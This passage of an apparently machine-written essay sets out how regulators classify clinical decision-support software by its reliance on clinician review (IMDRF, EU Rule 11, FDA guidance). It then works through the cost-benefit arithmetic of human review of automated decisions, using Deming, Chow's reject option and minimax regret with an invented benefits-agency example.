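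It can be hard to judge whether a decision is time-critical. The IMDRF puts an insulin dose calculator in category II because it considers treatment not normally time-critical, but the FDA describes almost identical software as supporting time-critical decisions.

### What the 2025 document adds

The matrix has no row or column for how a clinician uses the software in practice. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the matrix with a longer description of the software, including four degrees of autonomy. An autonomous output affects care without anyone intervening. A conditionally autonomous output does so only in some cases. For example, software may filter out normal results and send abnormal ones to a clinician. A supervised output takes effect without approval, but someone can stop it. A clinician considers a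 non-autonomous output and then decides.

The document also suggests that manufacturers consider whether the user has enough time to review the basis for the output, whether frequent alerts could make users stop paying attention, and whether users can follow the software's logic fully, partly or not at all. These questions address review intensity much more directly than anything in the 2014 matrix, but they are optional, and the IMDRF doesn't attach a minimum time or a category to any of the answers.

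Its main worked example is software that searches health records for people who may have prediabetes. Clinicians have plenty of time to review the patients whose estimated likelihood is above a threshold, but they never hear about the patients below it. Like the benefits agency's reviewers who see only refusals, they therefore can't find false negatives. The IMDRF still considers the risk fairly low because prediabetes is an early stage of disease and doctors have other chances to notice it during routine care. The same design would be far more worrying for a fast-growing cancer.

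The IMDRF says there is no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability that software will fail, and suggests setting it to 1. A manufacturer can then try to estimate the probability that a failure would lead to harm, which depends partly on whether a clinician would notice. This is a cautious way to compare products, but it assigns the same probability of failure to a system that is wrong in one case in ten thousand as to one that is wrong in one case in ten.

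### Rule 11 in the EU

The EU sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. A manufacturer can certify most class I software itself. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a *notified body*, an independent organisation that assesses devices before sale.

Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, as Bristows' *A forensic dissection of revised classification Rule 11* explains. It moves to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they may cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa or IIb, and all other software is in class I.

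The main part of the rule concerns the harm that decisions may cause. The official guidance adds the role of the software's information, following the IMDRF matrix. In practice, category IV corresponds to class III, category III to class IIb, and categories I and II to class IIa. The stroke software would be in class III and the heartbeat software in class IIa.

Rule 11 leaves very little software in class I. Bristows gives two examples, software that supports conception and an app for people with a communication disorder. The EU introduced the rule because most standalone software was in class I under the previous rules, even when it could significantly affect patients' health. But the change sent a lot of software to notified bodies that had little experience with it, and Bristows describes them as overloaded.

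The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) on medical devices, published on 16 December 2025, would rewrite Rule 11. It would make Class I the starting point and add the IMDRF's terms "drive" and "inform" to the law. In late November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would vote on the reform in December, so the existing rule still applied at the start of that month.

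The proposed changes to the classification rules seem unlikely to put software in lower classes, although the law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the Commission's explanatory memorandum presents some of the changes as having that effect. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2602170011*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, sets out the proposed software rule as a matrix in which every cell is in class IIa or higher. Bristows concludes that all software covered by the rule would stay in its present class. It criticises both the current and proposed versions for focusing on how severe the consequences could be and largely ignoring how likely they are, though the new wording, "with a risk of causing", might leave some room for probability.

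COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) raises a different objection, that manufacturers can influence their software's class by describing it as "informing" care instead of "driving" it, because the class depends on the intended purpose. COCIR, a trade association for makers of medical imaging and health software, would replace this distinction with whether a healthcare professional oversees the software. Software for a critical condition would be in class III without oversight and class IIa with it, so a radiologist's review would lower the stroke software by two classes.

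COCIR suggests that authorities could check whether a professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it, whether that person can reject it, and whether the oversight is "clinically meaningful rather than merely formal". These things are easier to investigate than whether software informs or drives. But COCIR's proposed text covers output "intended to be used with healthcare professional oversight", so a manufacturer could still obtain the lower class by writing a suitable intended purpose. COCIR also cites the IMDRF's 2025 document as support, although the IMDRF recommends categorising software before considering risk controls. COCIR could reply that oversight is part of how the product works, which the IMDRF does consider.

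The class also affects whether the AI Act's oversight duties apply. Article 6(1) makes AI in a medical device high-risk from class IIa upwards, where a notified body is involved. Moving software down to class I would therefore remove the notified body's involvement and, unless the software is high-risk on other grounds, the duty to design it for human oversight.

That link may not last, because the Commission's proposal would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, this would free them from the high-risk duties unless the Commission reintroduced some through a later act. Parliament backed the move by a large majority on 26 March 2026, according to Medical Device Network. *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur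 l'intelligence artificielle ?* (Wery, 2026) lists an end to double regulation among the results of the political deal on the AI Act that followed in May. It is less clear how far this applies to medical devices, so manufacturers should check the current wording of Annex I.

### When US software is not a device at all

In the US, the clinician's review matters most at the outer edge of regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some *clinical decision support* software, which helps health professionals make decisions about patients, from the legal definition of a device. Excluded software needs no FDA review before sale. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on the exclusion. Software has to meet all four criteria:

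1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from diagnostic tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

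The stroke software clearly fails the first criterion, and the heartbeat software almost certainly does too. Promising clinician review therefore can't exempt them from device regulation.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA (2026) recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient and flag missing or unexpected inputs.

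Two of the FDA's examples show that this information can determine whether a program counts as a device. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient using a database of clinical studies. It provides the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies those that best match the patient, so it can be excluded from the definition of a device. Another ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest matches.

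The chemotherapy program also shows that excluded software can be involved in decisions where errors can do very serious harm. According to the law firm WSGR, a 2019 draft of the FDA's guidance took severity into account by using the IMDRF's risk framework to decide when to enforce the device rules. National Law Review's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Technology* reported that the final 2022 version removed the framework. The exclusion now depends mainly on the type of data, the user and the opportunity for review.

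### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced the 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a small correction on 29 January. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) connects the update with the US administration's emphasis on deregulation and innovation. The guidance is not binding, but developers use it to decide whether they need to approach the agency.

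The largest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The 2022 guidance required a list of options. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics said this forced developers to invent alternatives when clinical guidelines supported one best course. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

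This change is legally narrower than it sounds. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has kept its interpretation of the statute. The agency still considers the antibiotic software a device but has chosen not to enforce the rules against it. Covington adds that the guidance doesn't explain how a developer should establish that only one option is clinically appropriate.

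Software for time-critical decisions remains outside the exclusion, but the FDA has changed the reason. C&M Health Law's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) describes the FDA's position that year, which was that such software did not meet the third criterion. The FDA now relies mainly on the fourth, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, though some examples in the guidance still cite both criteria. The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it will regulate the same software if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

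The FDA has also moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion. It distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician follows bad advice, from errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. It reasons that urgency worsens automation bias because clinicians have less time to consider other information.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls this controversial because doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work and the FDA supports its concern only with a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. The criticism of the citation is fair, but there is much more evidence on automation bias. It is more puzzling that the new policy relaxes the FDA's rule on single recommendations, which seem easier to accept without thinking than a list.

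### Relying on a review that may not happen

Under the fourth criterion, the developer must intend the software to make independent review possible. Whether clinicians do the review is up to them and their employers. The FDA's examples refer to a professional who is "expected to have sufficient time and training", but they don't specify a number of minutes. Developers may sometimes need usability tests, but the guidance sets no minimum share of errors that clinicians must catch.

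Suppose two hospitals use the same excluded program, and 5% of its recommendations are wrong, or 50 in every 1,000. If clinicians at the first hospital read the supporting studies and catch 80% of the errors, 10 get through. If clinicians at the second are short of time and catch 20%, 40 get through. The program has the same legal status at both hospitals, and the FDA has not reviewed its error rate.

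Regulators have decent reasons for relying on clinicians anyway. A doctor can combine a recommendation with things the software doesn't know, as the FDA emphasises. Software that only gives advice harms patients indirectly, through what someone does or fails to do next. Much of the excluded software is simple, such as vaccination reminders and drug interaction warnings, and full device review of each tool would be expensive for little gain. Regulators' own review capacity is limited too, as the queues at Europe's notified bodies show.

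These reasons apply only if the clinician actually reviews the recommendation. The medical blog DocNotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026) accepts the principle behind the FDA's approach but objects that in practice the quality of explanations will vary and automation bias is real. Urgency is also only a rough guide to how much time a clinician has. A doctor with a full waiting room may spend only thirty seconds on a recommendation about long-term back pain, even though it isn't urgent.

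A clinician who reads the software's output carefully will also catch few errors of omission, because a treatment or patient that the software wrongly leaves out may never appear on the screen. Someone would have to assess patients independently of the software to find those errors, and neither Rule 11 nor the US exclusion requires that.

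## When is a review worth its cost?

Regulators who rely on a clinician's review rarely compare the harm it prevents with the time it takes. The basic comparison is simple enough to do on paper. A review costs the same whether or not the decision was right, but it prevents harm only if the decision was wrong and the reviewer corrects it. A case is therefore worth reviewing when

catch rate × error probability × error cost > cost of a review.

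Dividing both sides by the catch rate and the error cost gives the break-even error probability:

break-even error probability = cost of a review ÷ (catch rate × error cost).

Suppose the invented benefits agency learns that a wrongful refusal costs 500 euros. A review costs 10 euros and the catch rate is 80%, so the break-even error probability is 10 ÷ (0.8 × 500), or 2.5%. Review is therefore worth its cost for the less clear refusals and the doubtful ones, which are above 2.5%, but not for the routine ones, which are below it.

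| Refusals | Error probability | Expected saving per review | Net gain from reviewing the whole group, per day | Error cost at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (700) | 1% | 4 euros | −4,200 euros | 1,250 euros |
| Less clear (250) | 5% | 20 euros | 2,500 euros | 250 euros |
| Doubtful (50) | 30% | 120 euros | 5,500 euros | about 42 euros |

The agency should review 300 cases a day. This costs 3,000 euros and prevents 22 wrongful refusals, worth 11,000 euros, for a net gain of 8,000 euros. If it reviewed the routine refusals too, it would spend another 7,000 euros to prevent 5.6 more errors, at 1,250 euros each, and the net gain would fall to 3,800 euros.

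Even with the best choice of cases to review, 12.5 wrongful refusals a day get through. Seven are in the routine group, which nobody reviews. Reviewers check the other 5.5 but miss the error.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Manufacturers had to make the same choice about the parts they bought. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician and management consultant, worked out a rule for them in *Out of the Crisis* (Deming, 1989, in the Spanish edition, *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*). He considers a factory that can either test each part on arrival or put it straight into the product and repair the product if it fails the final test.

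The factory has to replace a defective part whether or not it tests, so that cost cancels out. The decision then depends on whether one test costs more than the defective fraction times the cost of a repair. The break-even fraction is the test cost divided by the repair cost, which is the agency's formula with a catch rate of 100%. The factory should test every part if the defective fraction is above break-even and none if it is below.

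One of Deming's examples is a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit, at 30 cents each. The engineer in charge thought this made statistical quality control unnecessary. Replacing a defective circuit later cost 100 times as much as the test, so testing every circuit would have saved money only if more than 1% were defective, but only one or two in 10,000 were. The tests wasted nearly 30 cents per circuit, or almost 18 dollars on a set with 60 circuits, which was close to 10% of the cost of making the set.

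In another example, from a bank, Deming reaches the opposite conclusion and recommends checking every transaction. Checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost 500 dollars, so the break-even rate was one error in 2,000 transactions. The actual rate was at least one in 1,000. But Deming also says that a checker may find only half of the errors, or two thirds at best, and his formula ignores this. If a checker finds half, the break-even rate doubles to one in 1,000, so checking might only just pay for itself. Deming prefers to have two people do the calculations separately and a machine compare the results.

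It is tempting to compromise and inspect some of the parts. If the factory tests a randomly chosen fraction *f* of them, the average cost per part is

*f* × test cost + (1 − *f*) × defective fraction × repair cost.

The cost is a straight line in *f*, so it is lowest when *f* is 0 or 1, except at break-even, where every *f* gives the same cost. If one part is worth testing, so is the next, because the factory has no information that distinguishes them.

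The same would be true of the agency if it couldn't tell its three groups apart. Every refusal would then have the average error probability of 3.45%, which is above 2.5%, so the agency should review all 1,000, for a net gain of 3,800 euros. Reviewing 300 at random would gain only 1,140 euros. Reviewing the right 300 gains 8,000 euros, so most of the benefit comes from knowing which cases are likely to be wrong.

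Random samples are still useful for measuring the error rate. Deming insists that a factory that tests nothing should keep looking at what arrives, perhaps skipping some lots, because otherwise it won't notice when the defective fraction crosses the break-even point. The straight-line calculation leaves out the value of this information because it counts only the defects that a test removes. The US Labor Department's small audits of unemployment claims make sense for the same reason.

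A sample is much less helpful for deciding what to do with the rest of the same lot. Deming proves that if defects occur independently at a stable rate, the factory can't use the number in the sample to predict the number in the remainder. If quality instead swings unpredictably from one side of break-even to the other, he suggests testing everything or using a rule by the statistician Joyce Orsini. Under her rule, the factory tests everything if a repair costs at least 1,000 times as much as a test, and nothing if it costs less than 10 times as much. In between, it tests 200 parts from each lot, and tests the rest only if it finds a defect.

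Deming points out that the factory could apply the all-or-none rule lot by lot if each lot came with a label stating its defective fraction. Suppliers don't provide such labels, but a system that estimates its own error probability provides an equivalent label for each case.

### Chow's reject option

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked on machines that read printed characters on documents such as cheques. In 1957 he published a design for a machine that could decline to identify a character when the print was too ambiguous. In his 1970 paper he gave the rejection rule in its simplest form and wrote that rejected characters go to exceptional handling, "such as rescan or manual inspection". *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints both papers.

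The machine calculates how probable each character is, given what it has scanned. If the most probable character is a 7 with a probability of 97%, reading it as a 7 has an error probability of 3%. Chow assigns a cost to an error, a rejection and a correct reading. The machine should reject a character when its error probability is above

(rejection cost − correct-reading cost) ÷ (error cost − correct-reading cost).

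If correct readings cost nothing, this threshold is the rejection cost divided by the error cost. For the agency, that would be 10 ÷ 500, or 2%. Its actual threshold is 2.5% because its reviewers miss a fifth of the errors in the readings they check, which makes a review less valuable.

The rule minimises total cost because it picks the lower-cost option in each case, and the choice in one case doesn't change the costs in another. Among cases with the same error probability, either all or none are still worth reviewing. When error probabilities differ, only the cases above the threshold are worth reviewing.

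Chow also proved that the threshold equals the rate at which errors fall as more cases are sent to review. At a threshold of 2.5%, the agency's reviewers would have to look at 40 more borderline cases to find one more error. If the probabilities are accurate, no more than 2.5% of the unreviewed decisions would be wrong on average.

A system that picks the more probable of two possible answers has an error probability of at most 50%. Review of its decisions is therefore never worthwhile if it costs more than half as much as an error.

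### When some errors cost more than others

Chow's 1957 paper already allowed for some errors being worse than others. Reading a 4 as an asterisk, for example, may do less damage than reading it as a 9. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) applies the same idea to yes-or-no predictions that a person may review. Its system predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon on a given day. For illustration, the paper sets the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1.

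When the system predicts a safe day, the only possible error is a miss, and if the reviewer is perfect, the break-even error probability is 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. When the system predicts a warm day, the only possible error is a false alarm, and the break-even is 1 ÷ 3, or about 33%. No single threshold works for both predictions, because a safe prediction with a 5% chance of being wrong needs a review, while a warning with a 30% chance does not.

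Suppose a benefits agency loses 100 euros when it pays an ineligible claimant and 500 euros when it wrongly refuses an eligible one. If a review costs 10 euros and catches 80% of either error, it is worth its cost when the probability of error is above 12.5% for an approval or 2.5% for a refusal. Refusals therefore deserve more review than approvals.

A large difference in costs can also be a reason to change the automated decision instead of reviewing it. If there is a 10% chance that the river will be too warm, predicting a safe day has an expected cost of 10, while giving a warning costs 2.7 and a review costs 1. Review is the cheapest option here, but if it cost 3, an automatic warning would be best, even though a review would still be much cheaper than accepting the safe prediction. The basic rule takes the automated decision as given, so an organisation should also compare a review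 with the best automatic alternative.

Review also passes this test for the agency's doubtful refusals. Letting a refusal stand has an expected cost of 150 euros, and paying the claim automatically would cost 70, since 70% of these claimants are ineligible. Reviewing the refusal costs 40 euros, 10 for the review itself and 30 in expected harm from errors the reviewer misses.

### When reviewers make mistakes

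So far, the agency's reviewers have never overturned a correct decision. Yu and colleagues allow for that mistake as well. They assume that a reviewer has the same chance of being right in every case, and that a reviewer's error costs as much as the same error made by the system.

This makes a large difference when costs are unequal. If the river reviewer is right 95% of the time, the formula's threshold for safe predictions barely changes, to about 1.2%, but the threshold for warnings rises from 33% to 76%. The system always gives the more probable answer, so a warning's error probability can't exceed 50%, and reviewing warnings is never worthwhile. Checking a warning can save at most 3, the cost of a false alarm, but the reviewer wrongly cancels one in twenty genuine warnings, at a cost of 100 each time.

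Suppose the agency's reviewers overturn 5% of the correct refusals they see, and each of these mistakes costs 100 euros. The break-even error probability for refusals then rises from 2.5% to 3.7%, and the net gain from reviewing the same 300 cases falls from 8,000 to about 6,640 euros a day. In the routine group, a review would on average prevent 4 euros of harm and cause nearly 5, so the agency shouldn't review those refusals even if its reviewers worked for free.

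Yu and colleagues also prove that sending a set of cases to a reviewer raises the share of final decisions that are right only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases, whatever the model's overall accuracy. The agency's system is right in 96.55% of all refusals but only 70% of the doubtful ones, so a reviewer who is right 90% of the time would improve accuracy on the doubtful refusals and reduce it on the routine ones.

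In the river study, the model was right in 93.05% of the cases that the policy sent to review, so review could improve accuracy only if reviewers did better than that on those cases. Yu and colleagues tested this with simulated reviewers. Without review, 92.7% of decisions were right. Reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered this to 91.3%, and reviewers with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. The simulated reviewers made mistakes at random, whereas real ones probably struggle with many of the same cases as the model. An organisation should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy on the cases it sends them, since their accuracy on easy cases may be much higher.

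A review can be worth its cost even when it lowers accuracy. In the agency's less clear group, the error-prone reviewers would correct 10 of the 12.5 wrongful refusals but overturn about 12 correct ones, so accuracy would fall from 95% to 94.25%. The net benefit after paying the reviewers would still be about 1,300 euros a day, because a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful payment. An agency that judged its reviewers by accuracy alone would stop these reviews and leave more eligible people without their benefits.

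### What the rule takes for granted

The figure of 8,000 euros a day depends on the error probabilities being calibrated. If 4% of the routine refusals were wrong instead of 1%, the agency would lose 4,200 euros a day by not reviewing them, and its calculations would not show this. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data, which can give a better trade-off.

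The rule also assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors however many cases they see and however rare the errors are. If that share fell to 40%, the break-even error probability would double to 5%, and reviewing the less clear refusals would bring no net gain.

The calculation also does not include a limit on the number of reviewers. At twenty minutes each, 300 reviews a day take 100 hours of work. An agency with fewer staff hours has to skip some cases that are worth reviewing.

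The most doubtful assumption is that the agency knows what an error costs. It estimates anywhere from 200 to 2,000 euros. If an error costs less than 250 euros, the agency should review only the 50 doubtful refusals. Between 250 and 1,250 euros it should review 300 cases, and above 1,250 euros all 1,000.

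## What should be done when the cost of an error is unknown?

The agency can often decide what to review without knowing the cost of an error. Doubtful refusals are worth reviewing even if a wrongful refusal costs only 200 euros, so better information about the harm couldn't change that decision. Uncertainty matters only when a group's break-even cost, the error cost at which review becomes worthwhile, falls within the range of possible costs. It does for the less clear refusals (250 euros) and the routine ones (1,250 euros).

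An organisation can repeat its calculation with different error costs to see when review is worthwhile. Yu and colleagues did this in their river study, raising the cost of a missed warm day from 1 to 500 times the cost of a review. The share of days sent to review rose from 1.7% to 44% and then levelled off. When a miss cost as much as 5 reviews, their policy was slightly more expensive than having no review. At 10 reviews it was 19% cheaper, and at 100 it was 78% cheaper. A river manager who is sure that a miss costs at least 10 reviews can therefore start reviewing without knowing the exact cost.

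*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) reports a similar pattern for robots that hand over uncertain decisions. When errors cost little compared with handing over, the best policy is to accept every prediction, but when an error costs 20 times as much, the robot should hand over many of its decisions.

### Why the average is often enough

If the range includes a break-even cost, the simplest way for the agency to weigh the possibilities is to give each possible cost a probability and minimise the expected total. Suppose 200 and 2,000 euros are equally likely, so the mean is 1,100. Reviewing a routine refusal then saves 0.8 × 1% × 1,100, or 8.80 euros on average, which is less than the 10 euros the review costs. The agency should therefore not review the routine refusals, but should review the other 300.

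The agency would make the same choice if it knew that every error cost 1,100 euros. The expected harm that a review prevents is proportional to the cost of an error, so only the average cost matters. This assumes the agency is *risk-neutral*, meaning it considers a 50% chance of losing 2,000 euros as bad as losing 1,000 euros for certain.

When an agency makes a thousand small decisions a day, differences in cost between claimants mostly even out, so risk-neutrality about those differences seems reasonable. But a mistake about the typical cost doesn't even out, because the agency repeats it in all 700 routine cases every day.

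A mean of 1,100 is also fairly close to the break-even cost of 1,250, and some managers would want firmer evidence before acting on it. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on statistical tests for medical prediction models, argues against waiting, because insisting on statistically significant benefits would delay useful models and could require samples in the millions. It recommends acting on the best central estimate and using the uncertainty to decide what to research next. In its example, a statistician choosing between two bus routes should take the one that looks better today and perhaps collect more data before the next trip.

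### When the agency averages the wrong thing

The relevant figure is the average loss among claimants who are wrongly refused. This can be higher than the average loss that refusal would cause across all claimants if the system makes more mistakes about people who have more to lose.

Suppose 70 of the 700 routine claimants have irregular earnings. The system wrongly refuses 5.5% of them and 0.5% of the others. A wrongful refusal costs each of them 2,000 euros, and each of the others 1,000. Averaged over all 700 claimants, the error rate is still 1% and the cost of being wrongly refused is still 1,100 euros. But more than half of the wrongful refusals now fall on people with irregular earnings, so the average wrongful refusal costs 1,550 euros. Reviewing the whole group would save 12.40 euros a case, rather than 8.80, and would be worth its cost. Reviewing only the 70 would be better still,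 because each of those reviews would save 88 euros and each of the others only 4.

In *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*, Zadrozny and Elkan (2001) estimate both a cost and a probability for each case, and allow for the two to be related. They also point out that the cases with known costs are usually not representative. For example, a benefits agency hears about harm mainly from people who appeal, and someone who has lost a home and moved away may never appeal. Zadrozny and Elkan correct for this with a method based on work by the economist James Heckman, which adjusts for how cases enter the sample. They found that their approach did well against an earlier one on data from a 1998 data-mining contest.

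A small chance of a very large harm can change the decision. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a wrongful refusal does 50,000 euros' worth of harm, for instance because the claimant goes without medical treatment. The remaining 99% is split equally between 200 and 2,000 euros, as before. The mean is now 0.99 × 1,100 + 0.01 × 50,000, or 1,589 euros. That is above 1,250, so the agency should review every refusal. Even a 0.3% chance of the largest harm would be nearly enough.

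A small study could easily miss harms like these. If they happen to one in 100 wrongly refused claimants, a follow-up of 50 has a 61% chance of finding none, which would make its estimate of the average cost too low, and finding even one would make the estimate too high. The agency would have to follow about 300 wrongly refused claimants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. It may do better to ask directly what the worst outcomes are and how they come about.

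### What it is worth to find out

In the earlier case, the cost of an error was equally likely to be 200 or 2,000 euros. If the agency learned that it was 200, it would stop reviewing the less clear refusals and save 2 euros on each, or 500 euros a day. If it learned that it was 2,000, it would start reviewing the routine refusals and gain 6 euros on each, or 4,200 euros a day. Knowing the cost is therefore worth an average of 2,350 euros a day, or nearly 590,000 euros over 250 working days.

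This figure is the *expected value of perfect information*, which health economists use to decide whether more research is worth paying for. *Cost-effectiveness of direct surgery versus preoperative octreotide therapy*, which compares treatments for a type of pituitary tumour, describes it as an upper limit on the expected benefit of a study. The paper calculates the total by multiplying the value per patient by the number of patients over the treatment's effective lifetime. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* applies the same approach to medical risk models, and treats uncertainty as lost benefit because it can make the best decision harder to identify.

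A real study would be worth less than the upper limit because it could give the wrong answer. Suppose a study of claimants has an 80% chance of correctly identifying which of the two costs is right. If it points to 2,000 euros, the mean cost rises to 1,640 and the agency should review everything, which gains 2,184 euros a day. If it points to 200, the mean falls to 560 and the agency should carry on as before. Only the first result would change what the agency does, so the study is worth about 1,090 euros a day, less than half the value of perfect information.

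Whether the agency should pay for a study or for another reviewer depends on which cases still need checking. A reviewer who spends twenty minutes on each case can check 24 in an eight-hour day. If the agency currently reviews only the doubtful refusals, it could gain an average of 816 euros a day by having an extra reviewer start on the less clear ones. Once it reviews all 300 of the more uncertain cases, only routine cases remain, and an extra reviewer would lose it about 29 euros a day on average, so the study is the better investment. But if the agency can't change its number of reviewers and already checks the likeliest errors first, learning a cost that applies equally to all cases has no financial value, because it wouldn't change the order in which they are checked.

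So far, the agency has been unsure about a single cost that all claimants share. It might instead know that half of wrongly refused claimants lose 200 euros and half lose 2,000, without knowing who is who. A study of the average loss would then be useless, because the agency already knows it is 1,100 euros. But asking about savings or rent arrears on the application form could help a lot. If the answers separated the two kinds of claimant perfectly, the agency could review the high-cost half of the routine cases and skip the low-cost half of the less clear ones. Coincidentally, this is also worth 2,350 euros a day. An agency should therefore work out which kind of uncertainty it has before it commissions research.

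The agency also has to decide what to do while the research is under way. Suppose a study will reveal the true cost of an error in a month, and the agency could review today's less clear refusals then. Reviewing them now gains 34 euros a case on average. Waiting would gain 35 euros if a later review could undo all the harm, because the agency could skip the reviews if the cost turned out to be 200 euros. If a later review could undo only 90% of the harm, waiting would gain 31 euros. The agency should wait only if later corrections can undo more than 97.5% of the harm, and back payment rarely does that for someone who has missed a month's rent.

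### Minimax regret and reviewing some of the cases

All of this relies on the 50% probabilities, which are invented. An agency may have no good reason to think that 2,000 euros is as likely as 200, half as likely, or ten times as likely. Decision theorists call this *ambiguity*, and some recommend rules that don't need probabilities.

The economist Charles Manski (2026) describes two of these rules in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. The *maximin* rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. The second rule uses *regret*, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice would have been with full knowledge. This *minimax regret* rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

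For a routine refusal, the expected total of harm and review costs looks like this:

| Policy for the routine group | If an error costs 200 euros | If an error costs 2,000 euros | Average if both are equally likely | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review none | 2.00 euros | 20.00 euros | 11.00 euros | 6.00 euros |
| Review all | 10.40 euros | 14.00 euros | 12.20 euros | 8.40 euros |
| Review 42% at random | 5.50 euros | 17.50 euros | 11.50 euros | 3.50 euros |

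The 42% comes from balancing the two possible mistakes. If the true cost is 200 euros, every unnecessary review loses 8.40 euros, so reviewing a fraction *f* of the cases leads to a regret of 8.40 × *f*. If the true cost is 2,000, every missing review loses 6 euros, and the regret is 6 × (1 − *f*). Raising *f* makes the former worse and the latter better, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

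8.40 × *f* = 6 × (1 − *f*), so *f* = 6 ÷ 14.40, or about 42%.

The agency would review about 292 of its 700 routine refusals, chosen at random. Whatever the true cost of an error, the agency would be at most 3.50 euros per case worse off than if it had known that cost.

Deming's rule, by contrast, was all or none, because expected cost is a straight line in *f*, which is lowest at one end. Maximum regret is the higher of two lines that slope in opposite directions, so it is lowest where they cross. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) notes that minimax regret always leads to a mixture when there are two options and either might be better. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, says that whether a planner who uses probabilities mixes depends on the probabilities and on how the planner values outcomes. A planner who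 cared more about avoiding a very bad total than about achieving a very good one might also mix.

Manski's best-known illustration is a fatal disease with two possible treatments. Doctors know that exactly one of them works but not which, and giving both to the same person is fatal. Giving everyone the same treatment will save either everybody or nobody, while giving each treatment to half the population will certainly save half. Manski thinks reasonable people could defend either choice. But if a second wave of patients is coming, the case for splitting the first wave becomes much stronger, because doctors will then know how to save everyone in the second.

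Manski also suggests recalculating the mixture as evidence comes in. In an example about a new school programme, the share of pupils who take part starts at 32.5% and rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and then 100% as their results narrow the range of possible benefits. The agency could likewise raise its share of routine reviews from 42% to 62.5% if it learned that a wrongful refusal costs at least 800 euros.

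Random reviews can show an agency how often its refusals are wrong, but not how much harm a wrongful refusal does. When a reviewer corrects a refusal before it takes effect, the harm doesn't happen and nobody can measure it. To measure the harm, the agency would have to trace people whose wrongful refusals did take effect.

Manski takes seriously the objection that it is unfair to review one claimant's refusal and not another's when their files look the same. A lottery gives everyone the same chance beforehand but treats people differently afterwards, and democracies usually require equal treatment afterwards, with exceptions such as random tax audits and jury service. If the agency has to treat all routine refusals alike, the minimax-regret choice is to review none of them, because the largest regret is 6 euros with no review and 8.40 with full review. The general rule, given in *Econometrics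 For Decision Making* (2019), is to choose whichever option would have had the larger share in the mixture.

I am less comfortable with the rule giving different answers depending on how the agency groups its decisions.

If each group is considered separately, the best policy is to review 42% of the routine refusals and 97% of the less clear ones. If the groups are considered together, it is to review 37% of the routine refusals and all of the less clear ones, because the regret from unnecessary reviews in both groups adds up if the true cost is 200 euros. Expected cost avoids this problem because the best choice for one group doesn't depend on the other.

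The rule is also very sensitive to the ends of the range. If the highest possible cost were 50,000 euros instead of 2,000, the routine share would rise from 42% to 98%, however unlikely a cost of 50,000 was. Because the rule ignores probabilities, expected cost is probably the better guide when the agency has a rough idea of them, with minimax regret as a check on how badly the choice could turn out.

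*Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming* (2025) applies minimax regret to a system that can decline to decide, as it does when it defers to a person. When the evidence doesn't settle which of two answers is better, declining is the best choice if its largest regret is no greater than that of either mistake. This condition can fail when one mistake is much less serious than the other, and the system should then risk that mistake instead of deferring.

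### Precaution and its critics

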